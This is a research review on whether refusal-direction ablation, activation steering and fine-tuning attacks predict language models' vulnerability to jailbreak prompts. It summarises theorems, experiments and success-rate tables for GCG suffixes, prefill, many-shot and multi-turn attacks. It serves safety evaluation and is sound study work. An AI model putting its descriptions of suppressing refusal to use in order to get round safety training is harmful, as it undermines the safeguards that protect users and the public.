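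The experiment compared versions of OLMo 2 1B fine-tuned to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. Each version came from the first checkpoint where it refused at least 60% of the questions. More varied openings went with a higher stable rank and a smaller drop in refusals under ablation. The prompts and starting refusal rate were nearly the same across versions, so extra safety data can't explain the difference, although the number of training steps varied.

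The result comes from one small model trained to refuse a harmless subject. The experiment removed only one direction, so ablating several might restore the attack's strength. The paper doesn't test jailbreak prompts, so it doesn't show whether varied openings help against them.

The measurements by Abbas and colleagues fit the same pattern. The share of variance in the strongest component implies a stable rank of about 2.3 for the input-trained Llama-2, 2.0 for the original and 1.9 for the latent-trained model. When each model's own refusal direction was ablated, the input-trained model refused 38% of harmful requests, the original 20% and the latent-trained model 17%. This is weak evidence that concentrated refusal is easier to ablate, because there are only three models and the last two differ little. But latent adversarial training made Llama-3 much more resistant to suffixes, so a model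 with concentrated refusal may still be hard to jailbreak with a prompt.

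## Whether a prompt can produce the states that ablation produces

Latent adversarial training made Llama-3 8B much more resistant to suffixes than to ablation. One possible reason is that ablation puts a model into internal states that no text can produce. If so, a model could be unsafe in those states and still resist anything a user types. A prompt almost certainly can't reproduce an ablated state exactly, but it is much less clear whether it can come close enough to have the same effect.

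### Tokens that a prompt cannot change

Even a successful adversarial suffix can't exactly reproduce the full set of activations that ablation produces. Causal attention prevents the suffix from changing activations on the request's tokens, which come before it, but ablation removes the refusal direction from those activations too.

Rewriting a request or placing a role-play script before it can change the activations at the request's tokens. But chat templates usually open every conversation with the same tokens, and nothing the user writes afterwards can affect the activations there. Ablation also acts on these opening tokens, so no user message can reproduce the ablated state there unless the activations already have exactly zero component along the refusal direction at every layer.

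A prompt would also have to match ablation at every layer. Suppose a prompt produced the ablated state at layer 10. The unmodified model would then compute layer 11 as usual, and some of its attention heads would probably write along the refusal direction again. Ablation removes whatever they write along that direction, but a prompt cannot.

These differences may have little effect on the answer, which starts from the last template token. The more useful question is whether a prompt can produce the ablated state at a single token.

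### Why two prompts never produce the same state

The work on this question starts from a result about ordinary prompts. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that transformers are almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts produce different activations. Write r(s; θ) for the final activation at the last token of prompt s in a model with weights θ. If a developer draws the initial weights at random and trains for any finite number of gradient steps, then with probability one

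s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

The proof looks at the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the weights:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

This function is real-analytic, which means that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. Random weights therefore have zero probability of falling in the set where the function is zero. Training doesn't change this, because a gradient step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it into a set with no volume.

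The proof assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic, but the result also held when Nikolaou and colleagues tested real models. They compared 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no two with the same activation at the last token. In Llama-3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last.

Injectivity also means that a prompt can be recovered from its activations. The researchers' algorithm, SIPIT, uses the activations at every token position in one layer. It tries tokens from the vocabulary in the first position until one produces the observed activation, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, in an average of 28 seconds per 20-token prompt.

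### The theorems on steered states

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, asked the reverse question. A map is surjective if every possible output has an input that produces it. Here, that would mean that every steered activation has a prompt that produces it without steering. They define steering at a chosen layer as

r̃(i) = F(r̃(1), …, r̃(i−1), s(i); θ) + λv

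where F computes the activation at token i from the current token and the earlier, already steered activations, v is the steering vector and λ is its strength. They prove a result for each of three kinds of vector:

- **Random vectors.** The steered activation has zero probability of equalling the activation that another prompt produces at any token.
- **Difference-in-means vectors.** The same holds for vectors computed as Arditi and colleagues computed theirs, even though such a vector depends on the model's own weights.
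- **Vectors chosen to force a match.** Someone who knows two activations can set v to the difference between them, which produces a match at one token. The activations then almost surely differ at the next token.

The proofs reuse the argument for injectivity. For a difference-in-means vector, the function to study is

g(θ) = ‖r′(k) − (F(r̃(1), …, r̃(i−1), s(i); θ) + v(θ))‖²

where r′(k) is the natural activation of a candidate prompt at token k. The vector v(θ) is a difference between averages of activations, so g is real-analytic too. One choice of weights for which g is above zero then shows that a match has probability zero. This covers one pair of prompts at a time, but prompts are countable, meaning that they can be put in a numbered list. Adding up a countable number of zero probabilities still gives zero, so almost surely no prompt matches.

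The proof for difference-in-means vectors also assumes that the prompts used to compute each average don't all have the same token at any position. Chat templates violate this assumption because every prompt begins and ends with the same markers. The proof looks repairable, since a token that both sets share at the measured position contributes equally to the two averages, apart from the effects of its context.

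Mishra and colleagues conclude that successfully steering a model isn't evidence that it is vulnerable to prompts. They recommend that safety evaluations report the two separately.

### From a fixed vector to ablation

The theorems are about steering, which adds the same vector to every activation. Ablation subtracts (u · x)u, which depends on the activation x, so the theorems don't directly cover it. The argument still seems to carry over, and it becomes simpler.

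Every ablated activation has a refusal component of exactly zero. A prompt can match it only if its own natural activation also has a refusal component of exactly zero. Let

p(θ) = r(θ) · h(s′; θ)

where r(θ) is the difference-in-means vector before scaling and h(s′; θ) is the candidate prompt's activation at some token. Both are real-analytic, so their dot product is too. If there is one choice of weights for which p is not zero, then p is almost never zero. The same holds for every prompt on the list, so almost surely no prompt produces an ablated state.

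This is only a sketch, because Mishra and colleagues do not prove a version for ablation, and a full proof would have to construct the required weights for every prompt and token. Failing to match the ablated state exactly also means little, since a prompt with a refusal component of 0.000001 fails just as surely as one with a component of 10.

### Attempts to find a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three small chat models (Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B). For 10 harmful requests, they subtracted the refusal vector from the activations at every token, which is steering rather than ablation.

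SIPIT recovered the original requests from unsteered activations in all three models. With steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and request. Because the algorithm can try the whole vocabulary at that position, this is strong evidence against an exact match there. But a jailbreak prompt has its effect much later in the text, so a mismatch at the first token is only weak evidence about whether a prompt can imitate steering at those later positions.

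The researchers then had the algorithm accept the closest token at each position. This usually returned the original request exactly, and the model still refused it. Stronger steering made little difference. Mishra and colleagues take this as a sign that steering causes unnatural shifts that another prompt can't reproduce.

Simple geometry could produce the same result. Suppose steering moves an activation by 3 units, and every alternative token would give an activation 10 units from the original, at right angles to that shift. The steered activation is then 3 units from the original and about 10.4 from the alternatives. If steering moves it by 30 units, the distances are 30 and about 31.6. The original remains the closest however strong the steering is, so a search for the nearest activation will tend to return the original request, even if another prompt would suppress refusal just as well.

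SIPIT also looks only for prompts of the same length as the original. To test longer prompts, Mishra and colleagues put 1 to 64 sample exchanges before each harmful request, as in a many-shot jailbreak, using answers the model had given under steering. They then compared activations on the request and on a fixed steered answer, so differences in wording couldn't affect the result.

On Llama-3.2 1B, the activations were closest to the steered ones when the prompt contained no examples. The distance grew with the number of examples, while the attack began to succeed at 32 to 64 examples. The researchers infer that many-shot prompts and steering work by different mechanisms. On the other two models, the distance rose only slightly.

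Total distance between activations is a poor measure of whether two attacks share a mechanism. In the three-dimensional example used earlier, ablation moves the activation (3, 1, 2) by 2.6 units. The prompt that gives (4, −3, 7) matches the ablated state's refusal component but is about 5.9 units away from that state. The original activation is therefore closer to the ablated state than the prompt's activation is, even though the original still has its full refusal component. Dozens of examples in a prompt are likely to change many features of the activations that have nothing to do with refusal. Comparing the prompt with equally long prefixes of harmless exchanges would show how much of the distance comes from length and context, but measuring the refusal component would test for a shared mechanism more directly.

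The success rates for this experiment are also uncertain, because the researchers counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. One of the published many-shot answers responds to a request for a hacking program by describing a social media program that promotes a secure network.

In smaller experiments, an automatic prompt optimiser also failed to produce matching activations. A model can produce the same output from different internal states. Llama-3.2 1B could copy a steered answer word for word when instructed to, but its activations on the copied words still differed from those produced by steering.

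### Steering and a first-word attack

Mishra and colleagues' most practical evidence comes from comparing steering with a prefill attack that fixes only the first word of the answer. They tested both on 572 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of answers without a refusal phrase.

| Model | No attack | First-word attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 55.9 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
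| Gemma 3 270M | 49.8 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7 | 77.4 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 16.1 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 39.7 | 98.1 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 3.8 | 92.8 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3 8B after latent adversarial training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.0 |

Latent adversarial training completely blocked the first-word attack on Llama-3 8B, but steering still worked on 91% of requests. The first-word attack can therefore fail even when steering works.

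However, this doesn't show that no prompt can reach the steered states. Even if the trained model resists the first-word attack, some other prompt might still suppress refusal. Suffixes would also have been a better test than prefill, because they act more like ablation.

The scoring may exaggerate the effect of steering too, because incoherent or evasive answers count as successes if they contain no refusal phrase. Two of the three earlier tests of ablation on a latent-trained Llama-3 8B found much lower success rates.

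### Why an exact match asks too much

The theorems apply to a steering vector of any length above zero, so adding even a billionth of a unit to an activation would almost surely produce a state that no prompt matches. The model would still behave as before. Similarly, Nikolaou and colleagues prove that their algorithm for recovering prompts still returns the original text if noise shifts each activation by less than half the distance between the two closest candidate tokens. For practical purposes, the shifted state is still the original prompt's state, even though no prompt produces it exactly.

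Injectivity also means that two different jailbreak prompts never produce the same state. Two GCG suffixes could suppress the same heads and lower the refusal component by almost the same amount, but their full activations would still differ. If any difference in activations showed that two attacks work differently, every jailbreak prompt would have its own mechanism.

Even the same prompt may not produce exactly the same state each time, because software that processes several inputs in a batch can introduce small numerical differences between runs. Mishra and colleagues met this problem in their search, so they counted a token as a match if its distance was about ten times smaller than the next best token's. They confirmed some exact matches by processing one input at a time. Their proofs do not cover models that store numbers at reduced precision, although a 4-bit version of Llama-3.2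 1B gave similar experimental results. They leave approximate matches to future work.

The obstacle to an exact match is that text consists of separate tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved that GPT-style transformers can produce almost any output if an attacker can choose the input vectors freely instead of choosing tokens. Each part of such a model computes

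g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x

where LN is a normalisation step that keeps its output within a fixed range. The function f can then add only a limited amount, at most M. To get a target y, the attacker needs an x that satisfies x = y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side maps a large enough ball of vectors into itself, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map of that kind leaves at least one point where it was. That point is the required input. Applying this to one layer after another gives an input for the whole model.

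Jiang and Haghtalab used freely chosen input vectors to make GPT-2 output a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article published years after the model was trained. They note that their theorems do not directly apply to prompts, because a prompt can use only the vectors that belong to real tokens. Freely chosen vectors can therefore generally produce an ablated state at a single layer. With real tokens, the question is how large the gaps between reachable states are and whether those gaps matter.

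### Which differences matter

A jailbreak prompt needs to match the ablated state only in the respects that affect whether the model refuses. Let B be the set of directions that matter for refusal, and let P(x) be the part of an activation x that lies within B. A prompt s′ is close enough if

‖P(h(s′)) − P(h′)‖ ≤ ε

where h(s′) is the prompt's activation, h′ is the ablated one and ε is a difference too small to change the decision. The rest of the activation can differ by any amount.

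Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They found that common interventions often move activations outside the model's natural range. This is harmless if the change lies in the behavioural null space, the set of changes that have no effect on later computation. They call the change pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, so that the model gives the expected output by a route it never normally uses.

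The null space, the set of changes to the model's internal state that don't affect its output, may be large. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that very different steering vectors can have the same effect on the output scores, at least for small changes, because the difference between them doesn't affect those scores. A prompt could therefore have the same effect as ablation even if the internal states they produce are far apart in total distance.

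An intervention can produce activations that no text produces. Suppose the activations text can produce fill a disc of radius 1, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is √2 from the centre. Ablation similarly combines a refusal component of zero with the rest of a harmful request's activation. If text never produces that combination, the ablated model's answers could come from a hidden pathway.

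Prompts do seem to produce states close to those that ablation produces. Successful GCG suffixes, like ablation, usually suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. The suffix measurements cover only two directions, but they suggest that a prompt can produce this combination, which matters most.

The size of the change also matters. Yu and colleagues found that even harmless requests have refusal components well away from zero in Llama-3 8B. Setting the component to zero may therefore move that model's activations outside the range that ordinary text produces, while resetting it to the harmless average should not, at least along that direction. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports a related effect on simple tasks such as counting forward through the days of the week. Steering in a straight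 line moved activations far from their natural range, and steering along a curve fitted to natural activations gave more natural outputs.

Some interventions keep activations in or close to their natural range. In experiments on Gemma 3, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that steered activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and changed in length by no more than 10%. Activations from separate trials differed by similar amounts, but their cosine similarity was at least 0.997 in 95% of cases, so the measure is too coarse here to rule out a small but important difference.

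Researchers have no standard way to tell harmless departures from harmful ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that they don't know which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason, so they have no correct answers to check a method against.

### Counting prompts and states

A rough count shows how much the answer depends on the standard for a match. Llama-3.1 8B has a vocabulary of 128,255 tokens, so the number of possible 20-token prompts is

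128,255²⁰ ≈ 10¹⁰²

The model's activations have 4,096 dimensions. Dividing each dimension into ten intervals gives a grid of 10⁴⁰⁹⁶ cells. Even if every 20-token prompt landed in a different cell, the prompts would reach only about one cell in 10³⁹⁹⁴.

Each additional token multiplies the number of prompts by about 10^5.1. Prompts therefore outnumber cells at lengths above roughly 800 tokens (4,096 / 5.1). Current models accept much longer prompts than that, but having more prompts than cells doesn't show that every cell can be reached. Millions of prompts could land in the same cell while most other cells stay empty. Safety training might also keep the refusal component high for every harmful request, whatever text surrounds it.

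Matching the ablated states at every token is much harder than matching only the state at the last template token. At one layer, a prompt of T tokens has 4,096 × T activation values, which gives 10^(4096T) cells for only about 10^(5.1T) prompts. The gap widens as the prompt gets longer.

If only a few directions matter for refusal, there are more short prompts than cells. Dividing each of five directions into ten steps gives 100,000 cells, fewer than the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Twenty directions give 10²⁰ cells, still fewer than the number of four-token prompts. The size of the activation space is therefore no reason to think that prompts can't imitate the part of ablation that affects refusal.

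*What's the Magic Word?* (2023), which studies prompts as a form of control, found that a few added tokens could often turn even the least likely next word into the most likely one. The paper also proved a limit on what a prompt can do to a single attention layer. *When control meets large language models* (2026) explains that this limit grows in proportion to the number of tokens the user controls, so longer prompts can overcome more of the influence of the fixed text. Both results concern outputs, so they don't show that a prompt can recreate a particular internal state.

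Conversely, an attacker who can edit activations freely can always reproduce a prompt's effect exactly. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes how to write the effect of any prompt as a change to the activations on the answer's tokens, by subtracting the activations without the prompt from those with it. This change may differ for every token, whereas ablation removes the same direction everywhere.

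Researchers could test approximate matching by searching for a prompt that brings the refusal component at the template tokens to its average on harmless prompts or its value under ablation, within the variation seen among prompts that get the same response. They would then replace the rest of the activation at those tokens with its value from the ablated run. If the model answers the harmful request both before and after the replacement, the remaining difference doesn't matter for refusal. If a thorough search finds no such prompt, that would be much better evidence of a barrier than the absence of an exact match.

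## Whether weakness to internal attacks predicts weakness to prompts

Evaluators can't try every prompt, so it would help if an internal attack, meaning one that changes a model's activations or weights, could stand in for the prompts they miss. That hope combines three claims:

- Internal attacks rank models as prompts do, so a model that is weaker to one is also weaker to the other.
- Internal attacks bound the success of prompts from above, so no prompt works better than the internal attack does.
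- Internal attacks reveal which prompts will work on a particular model.

An internal attack can support one claim without supporting the others. Suppose one succeeds 30%, 20% and 10% of the time on three models, and the best prompt attack succeeds 60%, 50% and 40% of the time. The internal attack's success rates rank the models correctly but are far below the prompt attack's. If the internal attack succeeded 95% of the time on all three models, that rate would be an upper bound for the prompt attack but couldn't be used to rank the models.

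Ablation's success rate isn't necessarily an upper bound on the success rate of jailbreak prompts. For example, tuned adversarial suffixes worked better than ablation on the Llama-2 models with their system prompts in place.

### Models trained to forget biology

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested the first two claims on 65 versions of Llama-3 8B that had gone through unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case biology with possible uses in weapons. They used eight checkpoints from each of eight unlearning methods, plus one publicly released model.

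They measured accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of this knowledge where guessing scores about 25%. An attack's success is measured by how much it raises a model's accuracy, so this experiment tests knowledge recovery rather than refusal.

The five prompt attacks were GCG, a similar search called AutoPrompt, a search for more natural-looking strings called BEAST, a version of PAIR adapted to write suffixes, and a hand-written introduction. The six internal attacks were:

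- an optimised perturbation of the vectors that encode the input tokens;
- an optimised perturbation of the activations at layer 5;
- pruning, which removes the 15% of weights that seem to matter least;
- benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia text;
- two kinds of adversarial fine-tuning on biology papers, one that updates all the weights and one that trains a small set of added weights (LoRA).

None of these attacks is refusal-direction ablation, so the results are only indirect evidence about it. The layer-5 attack comes closest because it changes activations directly, but it searches for the perturbation that most raises accuracy and applies it only to the fixed text that introduces the questions.

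The table gives accuracy for the best checkpoint from each method. The original Llama-3 8B scored 70% without any attack.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best internal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
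| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 |

Prompts recovered between 1 and 14 percentage points, and internal attacks between 8 and 47. The methods rank in only partly the same order under the two kinds of attack. ELM was the weakest under both. But representation rerouting resisted prompts better than RMU did (2 points recovered, compared with 8) and internal attacks less well (40 points, compared with 31). TAR resisted both kinds of attack, but the resulting model scored 0.12 out of 1 on a test of written answers, compared with 0.78 for the original model, and often had trouble writing fluently.

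### The best ranking and the best upper bound

Che and colleagues next compared each internal attack with the most successful of the five prompt attacks on each model. They gave more weight to models that had lost the biology knowledge while keeping their general abilities. They plot the results. The figures below are second-hand, from a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI, but they agree with the paper's description of the plots. The last row combines the two kinds of adversarial fine-tuning by taking the better one for each model.

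| Internal attack | Correlation with the best prompt attack | How often it did better |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed input vectors | 0.58 | Beat 54% of prompt attacks |
| Perturbed activations | 0.66 | Beat 72% of prompt attacks |
| Pruning | 0.87 | Beat 20% of prompt attacks |
| Benign fine-tuning | 0.84 | Beat 51% of prompt attacks |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | −0.16 | Matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of 65 models |

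Pruning ranked the models best but was usually weaker than the prompts. Adversarial fine-tuning was the most reliable upper bound but was almost useless for ranking the models, probably because it restores most of them to about the same level. In the previous table, six of the eight methods fall between 64% and 71% under the best internal attack, which leaves little variation to compare with the prompts.

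A single training step on non-hazardous biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Fine-tuning on biology papers might have taught the models some new facts, but that can't explain all of the recovery. Fine-tuning also took far less compute than the prompt searches. It used between 1 and 16 forward passes and the same number of backward passes, while GCG used at least 5,120 forward passes.

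The evidence for the upper bound is less convincing because the prompt attacks it was tested against were fairly weak. Each attack used one piece of text that had to work for every question, which is harder than tailoring a prompt to each question. Many-shot prompts and translation failed consistently in early trials, so the researchers left them out. When they added a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, fine-tuning still did at least as well on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations were weaker than before, but the success of pruning and benign fine-tuning still tracked the success of the new attack.

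The researchers also tested whether internal attacks add anything for an evaluator who already runs prompt attacks. They tried to predict how well the strongest prompt attack would succeed on models from a held-out unlearning method. With three attacks as predictors, including internal attacks raised the share of variation explained from 0.77 to 0.82. This gain is modest, but it improves the estimate of the worst case, which is where an evaluator would most want improvement. Internal attacks did not consistently improve predictions for the average prompt attack.

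The 65 models are also not fully independent, since most are successive checkpoints from eight training runs. Che and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their p-values only as a rough guide.

### Three components of attack success

Che and colleagues also used principal component analysis to look for patterns across all 11 attacks. This method replaces many correlated measurements with a few combined ones, called components. Three components explained 89% of the variation in attack success on the unlearned models. Che and colleagues take this as a sign that different attacks exploit models through related mechanisms.

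The inference to a shared mechanism is weak. The five prompt attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, so a single component could account for most of the variation in nearly half of the measurements. Vulnerability to different attacks may also be correlated across models because shallow unlearning leaves a model open to many of them, even if each attack works differently.

In the paper's appendix, the researchers interpret the same data the opposite way. Internal attacks had weaker and more varied correlations with the prompt attacks, and the researchers suggest that the two kinds of attack probe models through different mechanisms. Success rates alone can't show which interpretation is right.

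### Nine versions of Llama-3 and harmful requests

The jailbreak experiment bears more directly on refusal but is much smaller. Che and colleagues ran the 11 attacks on nine versions of Llama-3 8B: the original chat model, seven versions that other groups had trained to refuse more robustly, and one trained to comply with everything. An automatic grader scored how fully the answers complied with harmful requests.

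Three components explained 96% of the variation in success, but a figure that high is easier to reach with only nine models. Fine-tuning again did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks, this time on every model except the one trained to comply.

The ranking result did not carry over. The researchers found no clear correlation between the success of internal attacks and the success of the best prompt attack. This is weak evidence against a relationship, because nine models are too few to detect a moderate one. With nine points, a correlation must reach about 0.67 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so even the 0.66 for perturbed activations on the unlearned models would have fallen just short.

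The upper bound also failed for a stronger prompt attack called Cascade. This private method from the company Haize Labs spreads the attack over several turns of conversation. Across the nine models, the success of internal attacks correlated with Cascade's but did not generally exceed it. For refusal, fine-tuning therefore gave a conservative estimate of vulnerability to single prompts, but not to a skilled attacker who can continue the conversation.

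### Same training, different jailbreaks

The third claim is about which prompts will work, so success rates averaged over many prompts can't test it. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* offers better evidence because it compares models prompt by prompt. The researchers used 1-billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 datasets, with three runs per dataset that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. They then made two safety-trained versions of each of these 75 models, using the same safety training with the examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models.

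Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. A model's vulnerability to a prompt is the share of its coherent answers that are not refusals. For every pair of models, the researchers correlated these vulnerabilities across the prompts and corrected for the noise of having only 20 answers per prompt. The table also shows how often a prompt that works at least nine times in ten on one model does so on the other, and the last column shows how often the best of 91 attack templates is the same for both.

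| What the two models share | Correlation | Reliable prompts that carry over | Same best template |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% |
| Only the pretraining data | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | – |

A correlation of 0.811 is still high, so prompts tend to be similarly strong or weak on every model. But changing the pretraining seed alters their relative strength almost as much as changing the data does. If one template leads another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the ranking reverses 25.3% of the time on a model from a new pretraining run, but only 2.2% of the time on a model from the same run with a different safety-training order.

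The seed seems to matter less than the particular run. Two repeats of one run with its original seed produced models whose weaknesses had a correlation of only 0.844 with each other and with the original's. Tiny numerical differences between runs on graphics processors apparently produced a different set of weaknesses.

### A common response to ablation

The researchers then ablated the refusal direction in 12 of these models, which came from three pretraining runs on one dataset, each with four versions of the safety training. Ablation raised vulnerability to plain harmful requests by a factor of 2.8 to 4.3, more than the doubling reported earlier. Removing a random direction from three of the models changed vulnerability by at most 2.5 percentage points.

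These factors come from using each model's own best layer and token position. The researchers also ablated a direction taken from the same layer and position in all 12 models. The table gives the percentage of plain harmful requests not refused, averaged over the four versions of each run.

| Pretraining run | Before ablation | Own layer and position | Common layer and position |
|---|---|---|---|
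| 1 | 24 | 96 | 46 |
| 2 | 29 | 91 | 94 |
| 3 | 27 | 95 | 93 |

Run 1 looks much more resistant than the others with the common layer, but is the most vulnerable of the three with each model's own layer. Vulnerability doubled in only 10 of the 12 models with the common layer. An evaluator who used one fixed layer would have wrongly concluded that run 1 was robust, when the direction was badly placed. When every direction works well, the models are so similar in vulnerability that ablation can hardly rank them, much like the unlearned models under fine-tuning.

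Ablation had a similar effect on the jailbreak prompts, raising average vulnerability from 49% to 96%. The average for plain requests after ablation was 94%, so the jailbreaks added very little. We would expect such a small difference if the mechanism were shared, but also under almost any other explanation, because 94% leaves hardly any room for an increase.

Although the models responded similarly, the refusal directions of models from different pretraining runs were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of −0.02, compared with 0.95 between versions of the same run. This is mostly because separately trained models can use different coordinates for the same information. The researchers fitted a rotation that matched one model's activations to another's on the same text, then ablated the first model's rotated refusal direction in the second model. On average, this had 90% of the effect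 of ablating the second model's own direction. Without the rotation, ablating the first model's direction had almost no effect.

All 12 models depended heavily on a refusal direction, and their average vulnerability to jailbreak prompts was similar, between 46% and 51%, but they differed in which prompts succeeded. Ablation's success rate can't reveal those differences because it is nearly the same for every model.

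### How much of the difference runs through the refusal direction

Measuring the refusal direction is more informative about weakness to prompts than removing it. In each of the 12 models, prompts with a higher refusal projection were less likely to work, with corrected correlations between −0.55 and −0.78. When models from two pretraining runs differed on a prompt, the one with the higher projection tended to refuse. The relationship was strongest at the last token of the prompt, in layers 13 and above of the 16.

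To test whether the projection causes these disagreements, the researchers gave one model another's refusal projections. For each prompt, they took the projection in a model O and expressed it in standard deviations from O's average, as z(O). They did the same for a model M from a different pretraining run. Then, while M was processing the prompt's last token and writing its answer, they added

σ(M) × (z(O) − z(M))

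along M's own refusal direction at layer 13, where σ(M) is the standard deviation of M's projections. This makes M's refusal component as high or low on each prompt, relative to its usual range, as it is in O. Nothing else about O enters M.

If the projection accounts for the differences between the models, the edited model, M′, should now break on the same prompts as O. The researchers measured how far it moved as

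closure = (r(M′, O) − r(M, O)) / (r(M, M*) − r(M, O))

where r is the correlation of vulnerabilities and M* is a version of M with a different safety-training order. A closure of 0 means no change, and 1 means that M′ agrees with O as closely as two versions of the same run agree with each other. For instance, if the edit raises the correlation from 0.82 to 0.90 and two versions of one run reach 0.98, the closure is 0.08 / 0.16 = 0.5.

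Over 12 pairs of models, the average closure was 0.49. Giving M the same values on the wrong prompts made the models agree much less than before (closure −1.23). The effect therefore depends on matching each value to its own prompt, not just on disturbing the model.

This is strong causal evidence that jailbreak prompts act partly through the refusal direction in these models, and that different prompts jailbreak different runs partly because the same text lowers the refusal component by different amounts in each. But about half of the gap remained, so other directions, layers or token positions must also matter.

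The edit worked at layer 13 but not at layer 11, the common layer from the ablation experiment, where the closure was just 0.03. A direction from a layer as late as 13 might affect only the first word of a refusal, so the researchers estimated the model's tendency towards a refusal word at that layer. Controlling for this reduced the link between projection and vulnerability only from 0.575 to 0.528. The best direction to ablate may therefore be a poor one for predicting which prompts will work.

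These internal experiments used 1-billion-parameter models, and the transplant used a single pretraining dataset. The vulnerability scores are also inflated, because they count every answer the judge didn't label as a refusal, and the judge missed many refusals. After checking against human labels, the researchers lowered their estimate of average vulnerability across their models from 53% to 28%. The relative differences were more reliable, since human labels for four models showed a similar gap between pairs that shared a pretraining run and pairs that didn't.

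### All four combinations exist

Weakness to ablation and weakness to prompts do not always go together. The versions of Llama-3 8B tested in *Beyond Surface Alignment* include some that are weak to both attacks, some to neither, some only to ablation and some only to prompts. The percentages in the table are attack success rates for ablation and for GCG suffixes.

| | Weak to GCG | Resistant to GCG |
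|---|---|---|
| **Weak to ablation** | Plain refusal training (ablation 83.5%, GCG 62.0%) | Latent adversarial training (ablation 91.0%, GCG 2.0%) |
| **Resistant to ablation** | Refusal training under ablation only (ablation 0.0%, GCG 50.0%) | DeepRefusal (ablation 0.2%, GCG 2.0%) |

All four versions started from the same chat model and faced the same two attacks, so differences between model families can't explain the pattern. The version trained only under ablation also shows that prompts can be more effective than ablation.

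The table is less decisive than it looks because researchers trained these versions to resist particular attacks, and training against a test often makes the test less informative. Models released without such training may still be weak to both internal attacks and prompts, or resistant to both, as Llama-2 and Qwen were in the HarmBench comparison. The table also depends on which prompt attack is used. CodeAttack rarely worked on the version trained under ablation, so using it would move that model into the bottom right cell.

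Most of the unlearned models belong in the top right cell, because internal attacks recovered far more knowledge from them than prompts did. TAR belongs in the bottom right cell if we count a model as resistant even when it can barely write a fluent answer.

A better test of the ranking claim would run the same attacks on many ordinary models. *TamperBench* (Hossain, 2026) covers internal attacks, applying nine kinds of tampering to 21 models with public weights, and reports that fine-tuning on jailbreaks is typically the most severe. Running one set of prompt attacks on the same 21 models, and ablating the refusal direction in each at its best layer, would more than double the sample that Che and colleagues had for refusal.

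### Closed models

The developer of a closed model can ablate its activations even though users can't. Casper (2025), in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, argues that developers should use fine-tuning attacks even on models that the public can only prompt. If an attacker with more access than any user can't make a model misbehave, there is good reason to expect prompts to fail too. He suggests that resistance to fine-tuning on a few examples could be the basis of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release.

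Passing such a test would be reassuring, but failing it is only weak evidence that a model is vulnerable to prompts. Casper notes that the best defences withstand only dozens of fine-tuning examples, so nearly every current model would fail, including some that resist most prompts. A developer also couldn't use the test to determine which of two failing models is safer to release. The supporting data all come from versions of Llama-3 8B, so it is uncertain how well the bound holds for much larger models.

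An evaluator without internal access could instead predict a model's weaknesses from its answers. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) does this with a fraction of the usual number of tests by comparing a new model with others whose responses have already been collected. In the seed study, responses to 50 randomly chosen jailbreak prompts identified a model's pretraining run from 75 candidates 98% of the time, which gives some reason to think that a few answers carry a lot of information. That works when the evaluator has already tested another version of the same run. For a newly pretrained model, even the closest relative trained on the same data may be most vulnerable to a different attack.
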